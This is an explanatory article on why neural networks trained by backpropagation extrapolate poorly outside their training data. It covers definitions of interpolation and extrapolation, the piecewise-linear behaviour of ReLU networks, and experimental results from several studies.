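# Why neural networks trained by backpropagation extrapolate poorly and fail unpredictably outside their training distribution

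## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by running through examples, each an input paired with the desired output, and adjusting the numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. Networks of this kind write text and steer cars. They do well at interpolation, which is predicting between known examples. A long-standing criticism holds that they do poorly at extrapolation, which is predicting beyond those examples, and that nobody can tell in advance how their outputs will go wrong.

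A single curve can show what the critics mean. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary network to the sine wave, using points from one full period, −π to π. The network's average error was 0.3% of the curve's average height over that period and 155.9% over the next, π to 3π. Returning zero everywhere would give an error of 100%, so the network did worse than a flat line. The fitted curve continues smoothly past π and eventually levels off, while the sine keeps oscillating.

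### How a network gets its numbers

The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its weights. The simplest case has one weight, w, and the output is w times the input. Suppose w starts at 1 and the only training example has input 2 and target output 6. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the target. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 16.

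Gradient descent changes the weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (output − wanted output) × input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a small step size, say 0.05, gradient descent subtracts 0.05 × (−16) = −0.8 from w, which raises w to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Another step raises w to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

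A real network arranges its weights in layers, each feeding the next, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, between them. Without it, the layers would reduce to a single straight-line formula. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1.

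Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, which is less obvious in a network with many layers. If a second weight, v, comes after the first, the output is v × w × input. With w = 1, v = 0.5 and an input of 2, the output is 1, which is 5 too low, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is −10. Backpropagation works backwards from that slope. The slope for v is −10 times the number that reached v, or −10 × 2 = −20. The slope for w is −10 times v times the input, or −10 × 0.5 × 2 = −10. These steps apply the chain rule of calculus, and a network with billions of weights only needs more of them. Gradient descent then uses the slopes to adjust the weights. Neither calculation uses any input that is missing from the training examples.

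The one-weight model described earlier settled on w = 3, so it outputs 300 for the input 100. The rules "add 4" and "square it and multiply by 1.5" also turn 2 into 6, but they turn 100 into 104 and 15,000. All three rules fit the training example, but the model can only learn the first because its form was fixed as a straight line through zero before it received any data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule rather than others that fit the data equally well.

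Every learner, including a neural network, needs an inductive bias to make predictions, which means it must assume something beyond the data. The essay *Alignment as Function Fitting* illustrates this with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Even a prediction between two known points rests on an assumption that the data do not contain. The complaint about neural networks must therefore be that they have the wrong inductive bias.

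In a network, the bias comes from the activation function, the arrangement of the layers and the details of training. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) showed the effect of the activation function in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*. They fitted small networks to samples from four simple curves, including a sine and a parabola. Outside the range of the data, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines and the tanh networks levelled off, whichever curve they were fitted to. When they used x + sin²(x) as the activation function instead, the network continued a sine wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height.

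### Distributions, support and the held-out test

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples are usually assumed to come from. Its support is the region of inputs where it puts any probability, which for the sine network is the interval from −π to π. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one.

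Test data can be out-of-distribution and still lie within the support of the training distribution. For example, if a driving network's training pictures are 99% daylight and 1% night, a test of only night pictures has a different distribution, even though training included some night pictures. The shift was more severe for the sine network, which had no training points beyond π.

Engineers usually test a network on held-out examples, which they set aside before training it on the rest. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the test score estimates the average error only on that distribution.

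Aguilar and colleagues give an alternative to the sine, a polynomial in powers of x up to x⁹ that approximates the sine near zero. The two agree to within about 1% on the training range, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 800. Both would pass a test on held-out points from the training range.

They also prove a general version. Suppose two rules differ by at most ε (as a root-mean-square average) over the training distribution, and each of n examples carries random noise of standard deviation σ. Somebody inspects the examples and guesses which rule produced them. Whatever method they use, for at least one of the two rules the chance of a correct guess is no higher than

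Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero and climbs towards one. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and a hundred examples, the ceiling is about 60%, not much better than a coin toss. Choosing between the rules by held-out score is one such method, so the ceiling applies to it too.

The result is narrow. With ten thousand examples, the same formula gives a ceiling above 99%, and with no noise the obstacle disappears. Data from just past the boundary, where the two rules begin to differ, can also distinguish them.

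The sine experiment, however, had no noise, so its data did in principle distinguish the two curves. Aguilar and colleagues trained one network on the sine and another on the polynomial, and over the next period both were about equally far from the sine (155.9% and 154.3%). The network trained on the polynomial missed the polynomial by 100.5%. A good held-out score can therefore mislead because the data may not determine how the rule continues, or because training may settle on something else even when they do.

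Standard theory is not much more reassuring. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) describes the usual kind of guarantee, which bounds the error on a new distribution by the error on the old one plus a term for the distance between the two distributions. More training data can drive the first term towards zero but does not reduce the second.

### The argument in five steps

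With these terms the criticism becomes an argument that one can check piece by piece.

1. Data constrain the function that a network computes only where there are data.
2. Everywhere else the inductive bias decides, and it is seldom right.
3. The similarity by which a network groups its inputs is not the similarity that people perceive, so people cannot foresee its errors.
4. The real world keeps supplying inputs that lie outside the data.
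5. Therefore such systems break down in open-ended settings, that is, in environments that keep producing kinds of situation which nobody listed in advance.

Training on an example at one input also changes the network's function at other inputs, because they all share the same weights. But training doesn't check the result at inputs where it has no examples. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes this for ReLU networks, which compute a patchwork of flat pieces joined at creases. Training places creases where the data bend. Beyond the last data point, nothing prompts another crease, so the outermost piece continues forever.

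Continuing in a straight line is sometimes exactly right. Rocha and colleagues point out that the absolute-value function, which turns both −5 and 5 into 5, consists of two straight pieces with one corner, and a ReLU network trained on an interval that includes the corner continues it with essentially no error. The second premise therefore depends on the word "seldom". They defend it by arguing that the mechanisms people care about, such as the inverse-square laws of physics, are mostly not made of flat pieces. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about which problems matter, and no theorem proves it.

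No single bias suits every problem. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports that a standard network's mean squared error beyond its training data was 1.172 for a sine curve and 0.0018 for a tanh curve, which soon flattens and so is easy to extrapolate. A modified architecture cut the error on the sine to 0.082 but raised the error on the tanh curve to 0.0076.

The mathematics of curve fitting does not establish the claim about similarity or the claim about the world. The word "unpredictable" depends on the claim about similarity. Suppose a network that estimates pressure from temperature always reads low above 200 degrees. It extrapolates badly, but an engineer who knows this can work around it. The problem is far worse if the errors occur at inputs that look ordinary to a person. Whether the world keeps supplying new inputs depends on where the system works. That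 claim seems doubtful for a machine that sorts one kind of bolt and much more credible for a car in city traffic.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody catches the errors or retrains the network in time. It also depends on whether the system can produce new data for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does.

### How strong is the claim?

The pseudonymous writer lsusr makes a strong version of the claim in "The Extrapolation Problem", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. lsusr treats the training data as points in a bounded region of space, called the interpolation zone, and calls everything outside it the extrapolation zone. (Whether this is the right way to draw the line is disputed.) On this view, more data only widens the interpolation zone, and no amount of data or computing power helps an algorithm that cannot extrapolate solve a problem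 outside it. lsusr applies the claim only to the networks in common use and exempts neural ordinary differential equations, a design in which the network specifies how a quantity changes from moment to moment. Based on the claim, lsusr predicts that language models of the GPT line will never design a transistor from pre-1930 texts.

One commenter objected that neural networks are universal function approximators, so a large enough network with the right weights could approximate whatever function extrapolation requires. The theorem behind this objection is real. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) gives it in its usual form: for any continuous function f on a compact set K (for ordinary inputs, a region that is bounded and includes its edges) and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g such that

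sup |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, over all x in K.

The largest gap between the two functions in K is smaller than ε. The theorem does not limit this gap for inputs outside K. A commenter who identified themselves as a professor of machine learning replied that, because the domain is bounded, the result is essentially about interpolation.

Another reply is stronger because it still holds if one picks a larger K. The reply was that the theorem holds for every continuous function, whereas extrapolating means picking a particular one. Suppose K runs from −π to 3π. The theorem guarantees that one network can approximate the sine across K and that another can approximate its polynomial imitator. But it gives no reason to expect training on the first period to produce the sine network rather than the polynomial one. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and the original objector had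 conceded that no algorithm is sure to find them. The same difficulty applies to a later suggestion in the thread that transformers (the architecture behind most language models) can in principle carry out any computation, including extrapolation.

None of this shows that networks cannot extrapolate. The theorem doesn't establish what happens outside the support of a network's training data, so the network may still succeed there, as with the absolute-value function. The appendix that states the theorem in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* therefore goes too far when it concludes that a network has learned nothing outside that support.

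The objector also had a better argument in reserve. What a network should approximate, they explained, is the procedure that takes partial data and returns a continuation, and a network can acquire good habits of continuation by training on a great deal of varied data beforehand. Aguilar and colleagues' experiments happen to include a test of something close to this. TimesFM, a forecasting model with prior training on large numbers of time series, received the sine points and continued them with an error of 8.9%, against 155.9% for the network that started from nothing. TimesFM had no further training on the task. But when it received the polynomial's points it continued those as a sine wave too, and missed the polynomial by 99.8%. Earlier training had given it a much more useful inductive bias, which was still a bias. (Most people shown those points would probably guess a sine as well.)

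The weaker form of the claim is that networks do worse and behave less predictably beyond their training data, though doing well there remains possible. This form is consistent with the successes, and it fits work in scientific computing better than the strong form does. Adcock and colleagues trained one network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another on the equations of fluid flow, then tested both on distributions far from the training one. As they added training examples, all from the original distribution, the error on the distant distributions fell too, but more slowly than the error on the training distribution. The strong form rules out such improvement unless the training distribution is widened.

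Adcock and colleagues also prove that neural networks can extrapolate accurately under certain conditions. The target function must be holomorphic, a strong kind of smoothness under which a function's values in one region determine its values in neighbouring regions. How far a network can safely extrapolate depends on how smooth the target is. The proof covers only the network that best fits the training data within a specially constructed family, so it does not guarantee the same for a network found by gradient descent. Still, for an important class of problems, the proof refutes the claim that neural networks never extrapolate well.

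The weaker form of the claim may be troubling enough for someone who has to rely on such a system. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, argued a version of it on a March 2026 podcast excerpted in the post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He said that for a great many tasks it doesn't matter that large language models only pretend to be intelligent, as long as the user stays in the region where the pretence works. He worried about what happens when the user leaves that region.

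## Interpolation and extrapolation: three definitions

People who argue over whether neural networks "only interpolate" often mean different things by "interpolate". Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls the argument a proxy battle. On this view, the disputants want to know whether a network understands anything, but they argue about interpolation instead, without agreeing on what it is.

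Interpolation can mean three things. A new input can lie between the training examples in a strict geometric sense, inside the region where the training distribution puts some probability, or along a curved surface that the network has learned. The second premise of the critics' argument is that away from the data, the inductive bias determines the network's output and is seldom right. Which inputs count as "away from the data" depends on the definition.

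### The convex hull

Push some pins into a board and stretch a rubber band around them. The region inside the band is the convex hull of the pins. In any number of dimensions, the convex hull of the points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages,

α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N, where no α is negative and the α's add up to 1.

For the network that learned one period of the sine wave, the hull of the training points is the interval they cover. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, by contrast, is a point with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. A weighted average of several digits blends their images, so a new digit lies in the hull only if some blend of training digits reproduces it exactly.

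A new point almost never lies inside the hull. It lies outside whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training point. An image falls outside if even one pixel is brighter than that pixel in every training image, and each added coordinate creates more ways for this to happen.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this to argue against the critics. They define interpolation as falling inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation as falling outside. They argue that above about 100 dimensions practically every new input falls outside, so the successful networks now in use are all extrapolating. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already included a similar conclusion, based on the same definition, in an appendix.

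Their main theorem concerns N training points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As printed, it says that as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³. The largest training set in their experiments had a million images.

The formula seems to be wrong for this question, and the true number is far larger. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) quotes the known result for a ball. The hull fills a negligible share of the ball until N reaches roughly d^(d/2), and that share is the chance that a new point lands inside the hull. For 100 dimensions this gives 10¹⁰⁰. For a solid cube the threshold is about 2.14^d, or 10³³. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random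 polytopes* (2018) also describes the requirement for the ball as growing faster than exponentially. These results are limits for very large d, so at d = 100 they are only rough estimates.

Balestriero and colleagues credit their formula to Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988). The formula appears to fit a related question, which is how many points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. A rough calculation gives 2^(d/2). Among N points in a ball of radius 1, the one nearest the centre sits at about the radius r for which r^d = 1/N. With N = 2^(d/2), that is r = 1/√2. A cut through this point, at right angles to its radius, divides the ball in two. The smaller piece has about (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the volume, which equals 1/2^(d/2), or 1/N, so about one other point should land in it. With fewer points the piece is usually empty,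 which leaves the innermost point outside the hull of the rest. A typical point sits much nearer the surface, where the same cut gives a far smaller piece, so it takes far more points to surround it.

The error doesn't weaken their thesis, because the correct threshold is even harder to reach. They also tested real pictures using ResNet-18, a standard image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. Using a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they chose some of the 512 numbers at random and counted how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Adding coordinates can move a point out of the hull but never into it, so the share can be no higher with all 512.

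*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) measured how far test pictures lie outside the hull. Every test picture in three standard collections fell outside it, both as pixels and as the 64 numbers in a trained network's last hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the distance ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) cites the 64-dimensional case to show that test pictures fall outside the hull even well below 100 dimensions.

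They then moved each CIFAR-10 test picture to the nearest point of the hull. A trained network classified more than 90% of the original pictures correctly, but only 33% of the moved ones. By the hull definition, this network extrapolated well and interpolated badly. The drop doesn't really reflect a flaw in the network, because the moved pictures look vague and a person would struggle with them too. Much of the hull consists of blends of training pictures that don't look like real photographs.

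"Networks only interpolate" is therefore false in this sense, at least for image classifiers, but the critics probably didn't mean it this way. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do on it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick keep the word "extrapolation" but restrict it to the scope of the training set, since nobody expects a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify X-rays. Their definition needs a criterion other than the hull for deciding which images are within that scope.

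### The support of the distribution

Most theory distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation using the support of the training distribution, which is the set of all inputs that could have appeared in training. This definition works perfectly for the sine network because the experimenters chose the distribution.

Nobody chose the distribution of photographs on the internet, so we can learn about it only from samples. Suppose a test photograph shows a cow on a beach and none of a million training photographs does. Such pictures may have had no chance of appearing, or they may only have been rare. We can't tell which from the sample, because even if one photograph in a hundred million shows a cow on a beach, a sample of a million will contain none 99 times out of 100.

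Random noise in a camera's sensor gives each pixel a tiny chance of taking almost any brightness, so every possible picture has some probability and lies within the support. Typing errors do much the same for text. On this reading, no input falls outside the support, and "networks only interpolate" is true of any network, good or bad. If the support instead includes only the training examples, every new sentence lies outside it, and the claim is false of any network that gets a single new sentence right.

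A boundary between common inputs and very rare ones would be more useful, but it would be a matter of degree, and drawing it would require estimating probabilities, which for photographs or text means fitting another model to the same data. The support remains a good definition for proving theorems and for experiments that control how the inputs are generated, but the critics' claim has almost no content under this definition when applied to the text and photographs that large networks learn from.

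### The learned surface

In reply to the hull argument, François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argues that a network learns a curved surface, called a manifold, for its training data and interpolates along it. Natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and he takes them to lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) gives a simpler example of a manifold. The positions of all mobile phones are points in three-dimensional space, but they lie on the Earth's curved two-dimensional surface.

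He illustrates this with two handwritten digits. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives a grey overlay of both, which is usually not a digit. A path along the surface of digits leads from one to the other through a series of legible digits. The overlay lies in the convex hull but off the surface, while the legible digits along the path may well lie outside the hull.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) uses a toy example to show why the hull measurements do not refute this. Two units in a network each respond most strongly to a different setting of a dial. The training examples are two settings, and the test examples are the settings between them. When the examples are plotted by the activity of the two units, the test examples form a curve that bends away from the straight line between the training examples. Every test example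 is therefore outside the hull in the plot, even though it lies between the training examples on the dial.

Balestriero and colleagues would not deny this. They ran a similar experiment with data on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions. The number of examples needed for the hull to contain a new point grew with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, even though the curve itself remained one-dimensional. The two sides agree on the geometry but disagree about which space to use when defining interpolation.

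The manifold account may explain results only after the fact. If a network gets a new picture right, one can say that the picture lay between known examples on the learned surface, and if it gets the picture wrong, that the picture lay off the surface. Testing the account requires fixing the coordinates of the surface without looking at which answers were right.

Bonnasse-Gahot tested small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 units. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. He fed the reconstructed values back into the original network, unchanged, and checked whether it still classified as well. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its performance, and the better classifiers needed fewer. In the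 compressed spaces of up to eight dimensions, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images. He concluded that the networks interpolate even by the hull definition.

This part of the result is weaker than it looks, because almost any set of pictures falls inside the hull once it is reduced to few enough dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues used a random linear formula, with no learning, to reduce MNIST pictures to ten numbers each, and 83% of the test pictures landed inside. They also warn about compression in general, after using eight popular methods to flatten the corners of high-dimensional cubes to two dimensions. No corner of a cube lies in the hull of the others, but the flattened plots did not preserve this property and made the data look much more like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's check that the classifier still works is a safeguard, but choosing among ten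 classes takes little information, so the compressed numbers may leave out whatever made a picture unusual.

His other finding seems more important. Distance from the nearest training picture was clearly a better predictor of error than whether a picture fell inside the hull. He could compare the two because, with 16 numbers, only about half the test pictures fell inside. The networks were more likely to get a picture wrong if it was inside the hull but far from any training picture, and likely to get it right if it was just outside but close to one. Hull membership helped predict error in some networks but not reliably in others. When distance was measured in the original 128 numbers, its link with error was also stronger in the better digit classifiers.

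This supports what Chollet calls local generalisation, in which a network does well near its training examples and gradually worse further away. The claim is testable because the distances could have been unrelated to the errors, and for some distance measures the poorest networks on CIFAR-10 did break the pattern. Its scope is limited, though, because all the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, and the distance can be measured only inside a trained network.

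### Holding out values of known factors

One can also fix the coordinates before any training by making each picture from chosen values of a few factors. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) used four datasets of this kind. In Shapes3D, for instance, each picture shows an object in a room, and six factors determine it completely: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, the object's size and type, and the camera angle. Another, MPI3D-Real, consists of photographs of real objects attached to a robotic finger and has seven factors. The networks had to predict the factor values from the picture.

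They trained more than 2,000 models from 17 approaches on different selections of the pictures. In the random selection, the training and test pictures differed only by chance. For the interpolation test, they removed some in-between values from training. In MPI3D-Real, for example, each position axis has 40 values, numbered 0 to 39, and they removed 5, 15, 24 and 34. For the extrapolation test, they removed the highest values, here positions 36 to 39. Every picture in these two tests had at least one value that was missing from training, so both tests lie outside the support. The interpolation test still lies inside the convex hull of the factor values.

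The scores below are for ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, trained only on these pictures. A perfect model would score 100, and one that always answers with the average would score 0.

| Pictures | Random selection | In-between values missing | Top values missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (object in a room) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
| dSprites (flat shapes, rotations below 90°) | 100.0 | 98.7 | 68.6 |
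| CelebGlow (generated faces) | 99.3 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| MPI3D-Real (objects on a robotic finger) | 100.0 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

Performance fell on every dataset when networks had to extrapolate. When they had to interpolate, it barely fell on the two simplest datasets but collapsed on the photographs. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easy because the floor, the wall and the object are always in about the same place, so a network can detect each colour at a fixed position, whereas in MPI3D-Real it must first locate the finger. Scores were similar on computer-generated versions of the same scenes, so the use of real photographs does not explain the collapse.

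The word "interpolation" doesn't fit some of the missing values in MPI3D-Real well. The object colours are numbered 0 to 5, but colour 3 doesn't obviously lie between colours 2 and 4 in the way that position 15 lies between 14 and 16. The objects also stood at only three heights, and with the middle one missing, the training data contained only two, which gave a network little basis for treating height as a scale. The figure of 29.4 therefore probably overstates how badly such networks interpolate along a well-sampled, ordered factor.

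The choice of network also made a large difference. On the interpolation test for MPI3D-Real, DenseNet scored 54.6, while a plain network with no built-in treatment of images scored −37.5, worse than always predicting the average. Training ResNet-50 first on a large collection of other photographs raised its score from 29.4 to 43.6 on interpolation and from 22.0 to 54.1 on extrapolation. This earlier training gave it a better inductive bias, as prior training did for the forecasting model that continued the sine wave.

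The errors were also somewhat systematic. When only one factor had a value missing from training, the networks still predicted the other factors nearly as well as before, although less consistently. When the missing values were at the top of the factor's range, networks of different designs made similar errors, predicting values too close to the training average. An engineer who knew which factor was out of range could have guessed the direction of the error.

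### Hyperpolation

Ord adds a third case, which he calls hyperpolation. Suppose all the data lie along a straight line drawn on a plane. Interpolation is prediction between the points, extrapolation is prediction further along the line, and hyperpolation is prediction somewhere off the line. His formal definition uses the affine hull, which is like the convex hull except that the weights may be negative as long as they add up to 1. For points on a line, the affine hull is the whole line. Extrapolation is then prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation is prediction outside the affine hull.

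It may seem impossible to learn anything about a direction in which the data never vary. Ord's examples show that it sometimes isn't. Take the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The constant 400 is 20², so the curve is a slice, at y = 20, through the surface cos(√(x² + y²)), which has the pattern of circular ripples around a stone dropped in water. The whole surface is simpler than the slice, and somebody who prefers simple explanations can recover it from data on one line, though they cannot tell from that line alone which side of it the stone fell on. Similarly, √(x² + 1) is a slice through a cone, as is the edge of the light that a lamp throws on a wall.

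A standard network has no such preference built in. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training picture. The slope that backpropagation computes for a weight attached to that pixel is a multiple of the pixel's value, so it is always zero, and the weight stays at its random starting value. (Some training procedures also shrink all the weights a little at each step, in which case this weight drifts towards zero.) If the corner lights up in a test picture, the network's response to it is not based on the training examples.

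Ord extends the idea to curved surfaces, where hyperpolation means leaving the surface, or manifold, that contains the data. He suggests that models do this when they fail badly on inputs off the manifold. He also describes systems that seem to hyperpolate well, such as some image generators that turn a single photograph into the next few seconds of film. These systems hyperpolate relative to the photograph, because they predict along the dimension of time from data that all belong to one instant. But they trained on a great many film clips, and relative to those clips they are presumably interpolating and extrapolating most of the time. So one has to specify which data a prediction goes beyond, as well as which definition is in use.

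### What is left of the second premise

If extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, the premise that neural networks extrapolate poorly is false for image classifiers. Nearly every test image lies outside the hull, so the network's inductive bias determines the predictions, and on CIFAR-10 more than 90% of them are correct. With a single input variable, as in the sine experiment, leaving the hull means moving away from all the training examples. This makes such demonstrations persuasive, but being outside the hull is not enough reason to expect the same failure on images.

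If extrapolation means leaving the support of the training distribution, the claim that inductive bias decides the network's output there is true almost by definition. Whether that bias is "seldom right" can be tested only where experimenters control the inputs, and in those tests the answer varied with the factor, the images and the architecture. "Seldom" is too strong for in-between values in Shapes3D and about right for MPI3D-Real.

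The manifold account treats the premise as a matter of degree, with the network wrong more often the further an input lies from the training examples. Direct evidence supports this version, although it comes from small classifiers and two collections of small images. This account is less convenient for a user than a boundary would be, because the distance that predicted the errors is measured between the network's internal values, and a person looking at the image can't see it directly.

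The premise of this report is strongest for hyperpolation, because the data contain nothing about the new direction and predictions there depend entirely on the learner's assumptions. The right assumption can still be enough, as the ripples example shows, but there is no reason to expect gradient descent to supply it.

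## What a trained network computes beyond its data

We can largely work out how a ReLU network's inductive bias determines its output where there are no data, starting with a single unit.

### Flat pieces joined at creases

A unit in the hidden layer of such a network multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a constant b and applies ReLU. Its output is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other, with a corner, or crease, where they meet. The network's output is a weighted sum of many such units. Between two neighbouring creases, every unit's output is a straight line, so their weighted sum is also a straight line. Two units are enough to compute the absolute-value function, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

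With two inputs, each crease is a line across a plane, and the graph of the network looks like a sheet of paper with many folds. With more inputs, the creases cut the input space into regions. In region i the network computes

f(x) = Wᵢx + bᵢ

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are the same throughout the region. A further layer adds creases wherever the input to one of its units crosses zero. But it receives flat pieces and can only combine them into more flat pieces, so depth never bends any of them.

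A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many creases. Any straight path outwards reaches a last crease, after which the final piece continues forever. The random starting weights may place a few creases beyond the data. If a unit is off for every training example, backpropagation gives its weights a slope of zero, so training doesn't change them. If that unit switches on further out, it adds a contribution that no example corrected.

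Suppose a network fits x² on the interval from −3 to 3, and its last piece is the line 5x − 6, which passes through (2, 4) and (3, 9). At x = 10 the network outputs 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it outputs 494 instead of 10,000. If the last piece instead passed through (3, 9) with slope 6, the parabola's slope at that point, the output at x = 10 would be 51.

### What more data buys

The same example gives the error inside the range. A straight piece that meets the parabola at a and b is the line (a + b)x − ab, and its height above the parabola is

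(a + b)x − ab − x² = (x − a)(b − x).

The error is zero at a and b and largest halfway between them, where it equals h²/4 for a piece of width h = b − a. Between 2 and 3, the largest error is 0.25, since the line gives 6.5 at x = 2.5 and x² is 6.25. The second derivative f″ measures how sharply a curve bends. For x² it is 2, so the largest error can also be written as f″h²/8. For other smooth curves, the same formula gives an upper limit on the error if f″ is replaced by the largest value of |f″| on the piece. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the error to a quarter.

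The expression (x − a)(b − x) also gives the error outside the piece. With a = 2 and b = 3, it gives −56 at x = 10, where the line's value is 44 and the parabola's is 100. If more data and more units shrink the last piece to between 2.9 and 3, the largest error on that piece falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the error at x = 10 falls only from 56 to 49.7. The error at 10 never drops below 49, however narrow the piece becomes, because the slope of the last piece can at most match the parabola's slope at 3.

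Trained networks do worse than this geometry allows. Shifting a straight piece down slightly, so that it cuts through the curve, can halve its largest error and lower the limit to f″h²/16. Rocha and colleagues trained 24 small networks on x² and found errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times that limit. They also raised the number of training points from 5 to 150 while keeping a network at twelve hidden units. The number of creases the network used rose only from 10 to 12, but its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the creases were better placed.

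For a target that curves in every direction, the number of pieces needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An error of ε requires pieces about √ε wide along every input, so d inputs require about ε^(−d/2) pieces. For ε = 0.01, that is ten pieces with one input and ten billion with ten inputs. Networks do learn from pictures with hundreds of inputs, so many real tasks must require far fewer pieces than this formula gives.

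### Straight lines along every ray

In principle, a network's last crease could lie far beyond the data, and the network could follow the true curve until it straightened out there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that under certain conditions the network straightens out quickly.

Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error. Choose any direction v from the origin and move out along it to the point tv. Then take a further step of length h in the same direction. As t grows, the change in the output approaches β·h, where β is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. More precisely,

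| (f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h − β | < ε

once t is of the order of 1/ε. Going ten times further out makes the output about ten times closer to a straight line.

The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel. Take the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight, once at input x and once at input x′, multiply the two slopes for each weight and add up the products:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

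where the θᵢ are the weights. K measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In most networks K changes as the weights do. But if the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitely small steps, K stays fixed throughout training. The trained network then has an explicit formula,

f(x) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)) · K_train⁻¹ · Y

where Y lists the training outputs and K_train is the table of K between all pairs of training inputs. This is kernel regression, an older method that predicts from similarities to known examples.

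The same function can also be written as a weighted sum of fixed features. Of all such sums that fit the examples, it is the one with the smallest coefficients. For ReLU, each feature includes a switch that is on when w·x + b is positive, for some random w and b. At the point tv, the switch depends on the sign of t(w·v) + b. When t is large, the first term outweighs b in nearly every feature, so a further step along v does not flip the switch, and the feature changes in exact proportion to the step. The exceptions are features whose w is almost perpendicular to v. In a step of length h, a fraction of roughly h/t² of the switches flip, and each flip has an effect proportional to t. Their total effect is about h/t, so the error in the slope is about 1/t.

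Real networks have finite width, and their K does change, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths, widths and step sizes on several curves. Just outside the data, a straight line along each ray from the origin accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is straight along every ray from the origin despite its creases.

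### When a straight line is the right answer

Extrapolating in straight lines, which fails on the parabola, helps when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same infinitely wide setting, the network can learn a linear function of d inputs exactly, at every distance, from as few as 2d well-chosen examples. For two inputs, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough. With randomly drawn examples, the network converges to the right function as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin.

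The condition on directions is stricter than for ordinary linear regression. Two positive inputs are enough to determine a straight line, but a ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of a crease. For example, ReLU(x) matches y = x for positive numbers but gives zero for negative ones. In the experiments, errors on linear targets rose sharply when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign.

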